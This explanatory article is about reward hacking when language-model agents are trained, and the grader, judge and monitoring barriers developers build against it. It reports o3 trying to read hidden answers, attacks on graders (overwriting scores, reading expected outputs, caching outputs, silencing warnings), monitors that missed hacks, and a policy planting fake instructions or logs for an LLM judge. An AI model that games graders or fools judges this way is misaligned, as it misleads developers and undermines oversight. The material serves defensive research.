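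Because the policy doesn't carry the answer key from one attempt to the next, training would teach it to work out where a question came from and where its answers might be. METR saw behaviour consistent with this on one programming task, where o3 often acted as if the answers were accessible when they weren't, and tried to write code to read them. METR suspects that o3 learned to do this from reward hacking during training.

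At a rate of 0.16%, a policy would recover the key about 160 times in 100,000 attempts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with more than 100 million attempts. The rate would probably be lower at the start of training, because few training runs would allow a single attempt the around 30 million tokens that Claude processed on one of the BrowseComp questions.

### Separating the policy's code from the grader

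Beam is Reflection AI's open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and much of its training consisted of programming tasks. The policy edits a copy of a software project, and hidden tests check whether the edited program does what the task requires. Reflection AI takes only the policy's changes (a *patch*) and tests them in a separate environment, so any tampering with the test software in the policy's own environment doesn't affect the grade. For command-line tasks, Reflection AI at first ran the tests in the same environment as the policy. It found this "generally not robust to reward hacking" and separated the two.

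A separate environment isn't enough by itself, because the grader still has to run the policy's code. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) designed the graders for *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, on the assumption that this code may be hostile. They used the benchmark to test models rather than train them, but the same safeguards would suit training.

Their grader rebuilds the program from its source code and ignores any already built program the agent left behind, since that might not match the source. It then runs the result under a restricted user account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. Before computing the score, it shuts down all the agent's processes.

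During development, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders. The table describes four attacks that worked and the barrier that each one led to.

| What the submission exploited | Result before the fix | Barrier added |
|---|---|---|
| It could overwrite the score | Passed | The score goes through a channel that the agent can't write to |
| It could read the expected outputs | 62 of 133 cases passed | Only the administrator account can read them |
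| It could include a hidden copy of the official program | Passed | The grader scans all the agent's files for official code, including compressed ones |
| The speed test repeated its inputs, so it could store the outputs | 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |

### Answers in project history and in the model's memory

Many programming tasks come from real software projects. The policy starts from the version before a known change and has to make that change. But the project usually keeps a record of all its versions, and the later ones contain the answer. Reflection AI removes this later history, along with other files that could expose the solution.

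It also creates tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the policy to rebuild it. For these tasks, it scans for surviving copies of the deleted code and has other agents try to pass by recovering that code.

For web search tasks, Reflection AI blocks pages known to contain answers and any page whose text resembles both the question and its answer. The second filter couldn't have recognised an encrypted answer key like BrowseComp's, but the policy had only a search tool and a page reader in these tasks, so it couldn't have run a program to decrypt one. Zeng and colleagues go further and block all internet access except the connection to the model itself in 56 of their 69 tasks.

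None of this removes an answer that the policy memorised in earlier training. Many of Zeng and colleagues' tasks involve rebuilding well-known public software whose official tests are online. Their graders for upgrade tasks therefore include altered versions of these tests, with outputs the agent has never seen. They also checked how much code the agents had copied in tasks based on one library. Across 252 steps, the median share of added lines that also appeared in the original project was 9%, and the highest was 21%. Some lines would match by chance, and the count would miss copies that had been renamed or reformatted.

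### A second judge that looks for hacks

When a patch passed the tests in Beam's training, another judge examined it for signs of hacking, such as altered tests or hard-coded outputs. If the judge found a hack, the attempt earned the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. Reflection AI updated this judge's rubric during the run as the policy discovered new hacks.

The judge saw the patch but not the steps that led to it, so it could only notice leaks that were visible in the code. It could have caught o3's speed hack, because the submitted code took the answer from the scoring program. A fix copied from a project's later history looks just like an honest fix, so that history still has to be removed even when there is a judge. Similarly, the answers in the two BrowseComp runs were correct, and only the record of the model's steps showed where they came from.

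Checks of such records also miss some hacks. On one set of runs, METR compared a model that read the records with a search for suspiciously high scores. Together they found five runs with hacks, of which the model missed one and the search missed two. METR calls its monitoring model crude and thinks a much more accurate one may be feasible.

The second judge's verdict is part of the reward, so the policy can learn to get past this judge as well. METR warns that penalising the hacks a monitor detects may teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggests fixing the scoring flaw instead. Reflection AI penalised hacks and also removed tasks on which it had observed new hacks. It monitored the policy's reasoning for signs of intent to hack, but didn't train directly on the result, which reduces the incentive to hide such reasoning.

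Some of the evidence that these barriers work comes from tests against known attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested each new check against the attack that had prompted it and against the reference solutions, to confirm that it stopped the attack without rejecting correct work. Reflection AI gave an attacking agent a catalogue of hacks and discarded every command-line task it managed to hack. These tests can't measure how often a policy would find an attack nobody had thought of.

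Beam's scores on tasks kept out of training are broader evidence. Its score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, rose from 35% to 41% over the last fifth of the run. Hacks that work only on the training graders wouldn't produce such a gain, so the policy must have learned some real skill. The scores don't show how many hacks earned reward during training or which barrier blocked the most of them.

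### Hiding the solution from the reward writer

Private information can also make scoring worse. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) created 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate ordinary software, such as spreadsheets and email. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a program that scores the state the agent leaves behind. Language-model agents built all three, as well as an example of the finished state.

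Wang and colleagues report that when one agent both builds the finished state and writes the scoring program, the program "tends to re-check the construction procedure". Suppose a task asks for a light-red highlight on every revenue figure below the average, and the solution script colours cells C4 and C9 in one particular red. A scoring program based on that script might check only those two cells for that exact colour. It would then reject an agent that used a slightly different light red, and accept one that coloured the whole column in the script's red.

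Wang and colleagues therefore had a second agent write the scoring program. This agent can read the instruction and inspect the starting and finished states, but it can't open the scripts that produced them, so it has to work out for itself what the task requires. Its program must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished one. An automatic scan also rejects shallow checks, such as giving points because a file exists or full marks without inspecting anything. If any of these conditions isn't met, the agents revise their work, for up to five rounds.

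A program can score those two states correctly and still score many others wrongly. Several models therefore reviewed each task, and then a strong model attempted it. Another model compared the final screen with the instruction, and if its verdicts differed too much from the program's scores, the task went back for revision. The review and the trial attempts removed about 4,400 of roughly 36,500 tasks.

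The evidence that the barrier works is indirect. On OSWorld-Verified, a separate test of computer use, the smaller of two trained models improved from 54.5% to 62.1%. Training was stable at three dataset sizes, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the rewards are sound, since exploitable rewards often make training unstable. But training can also stay stable while a policy exploits the reward, as happened with several judges in other experiments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some checks may still be too loose. Their programs also check only the final state, so they can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of steps that ends in the same state.

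Reflection AI used a similar barrier when it reviewed programming tasks. In one review, a model checked whether the instructions and visible code specified everything the tests required. The model didn't see the reference solution, because it might then have filled gaps in the instructions with information the policy wouldn't have.

### When the judge reads what the policy wrote

Beam also trained on office work, where the policy produces reports, spreadsheets and presentations. No simple test can grade these, so a judge with tools opened the files, checked the calculations and compared them with the sources. The judge worked in a trusted environment separate from the policy's. This protects the judge's tools, but the policy's files still have to enter that environment for the judge to inspect them.

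The policy can influence the judge through any file that it can write to and the judge reads as evidence. A language model judge receives its instructions, the rubric and the file's contents as text, and it can confuse one with another. The policy might write a note that looks like an instruction from the developers, or a false log of successful tests. An unsupported claim of success in a response can mislead the judge in much the same way, but the judge may trust a separate file more because it looks like independent evidence. Opening more files gives the policy more places to plant such material.

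Reflection AI measured a related weakness in models that work as assistants. It planted an instruction in an email or other material the model read during a task, and recorded how often the model followed it. A short warning in the prompt told the model to ignore such instructions. The table gives the results on two sets of tasks.

| Model | First set, no warning | First set, warning | Second set, no warning | Second set, warning |
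|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the stronger of the two training judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments. These models weren't acting as judges in this test, so the rates may not apply to judges. The test also used one fixed message, whereas a policy in training could try many.

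The policy can write "all tests passed" in a log without running any tests, but it can't easily make a broken program pass tests that the judge runs itself. One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks asks the agent to move an old web application to newer versions of its software and replace outdated functions. When the researchers attacked an early version of the grader, they got past its check for outdated functions by changing the settings to silence the warnings about them. The repaired grader captures the warnings inside the running application, where the settings can't silence them. It also gets the version number from the running application instead of from a file. These checks require the grader to run the agent's code, so they depend on the restricted accounts and separate environments that keep that code away from the score.

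Web pages pose the same problem if the policy can edit or publish them. The policy could create a page that supports its claim and cite it, and a judge that opened the page would find evidence for the claim. Developers can prevent this by giving the judge copies of pages saved before the attempt began, or by letting the policy read the web but not post to it.

For office work, Reflection AI added a judge that examined both the finished files and the record of how the policy produced them. The record can show shortcuts that aren't visible in the files, and the policy can't easily falsify the parts that the environment writes, such as which files it opened. But the record also contains the policy's own commands and comments, which the policy can use to send messages to this judge too.
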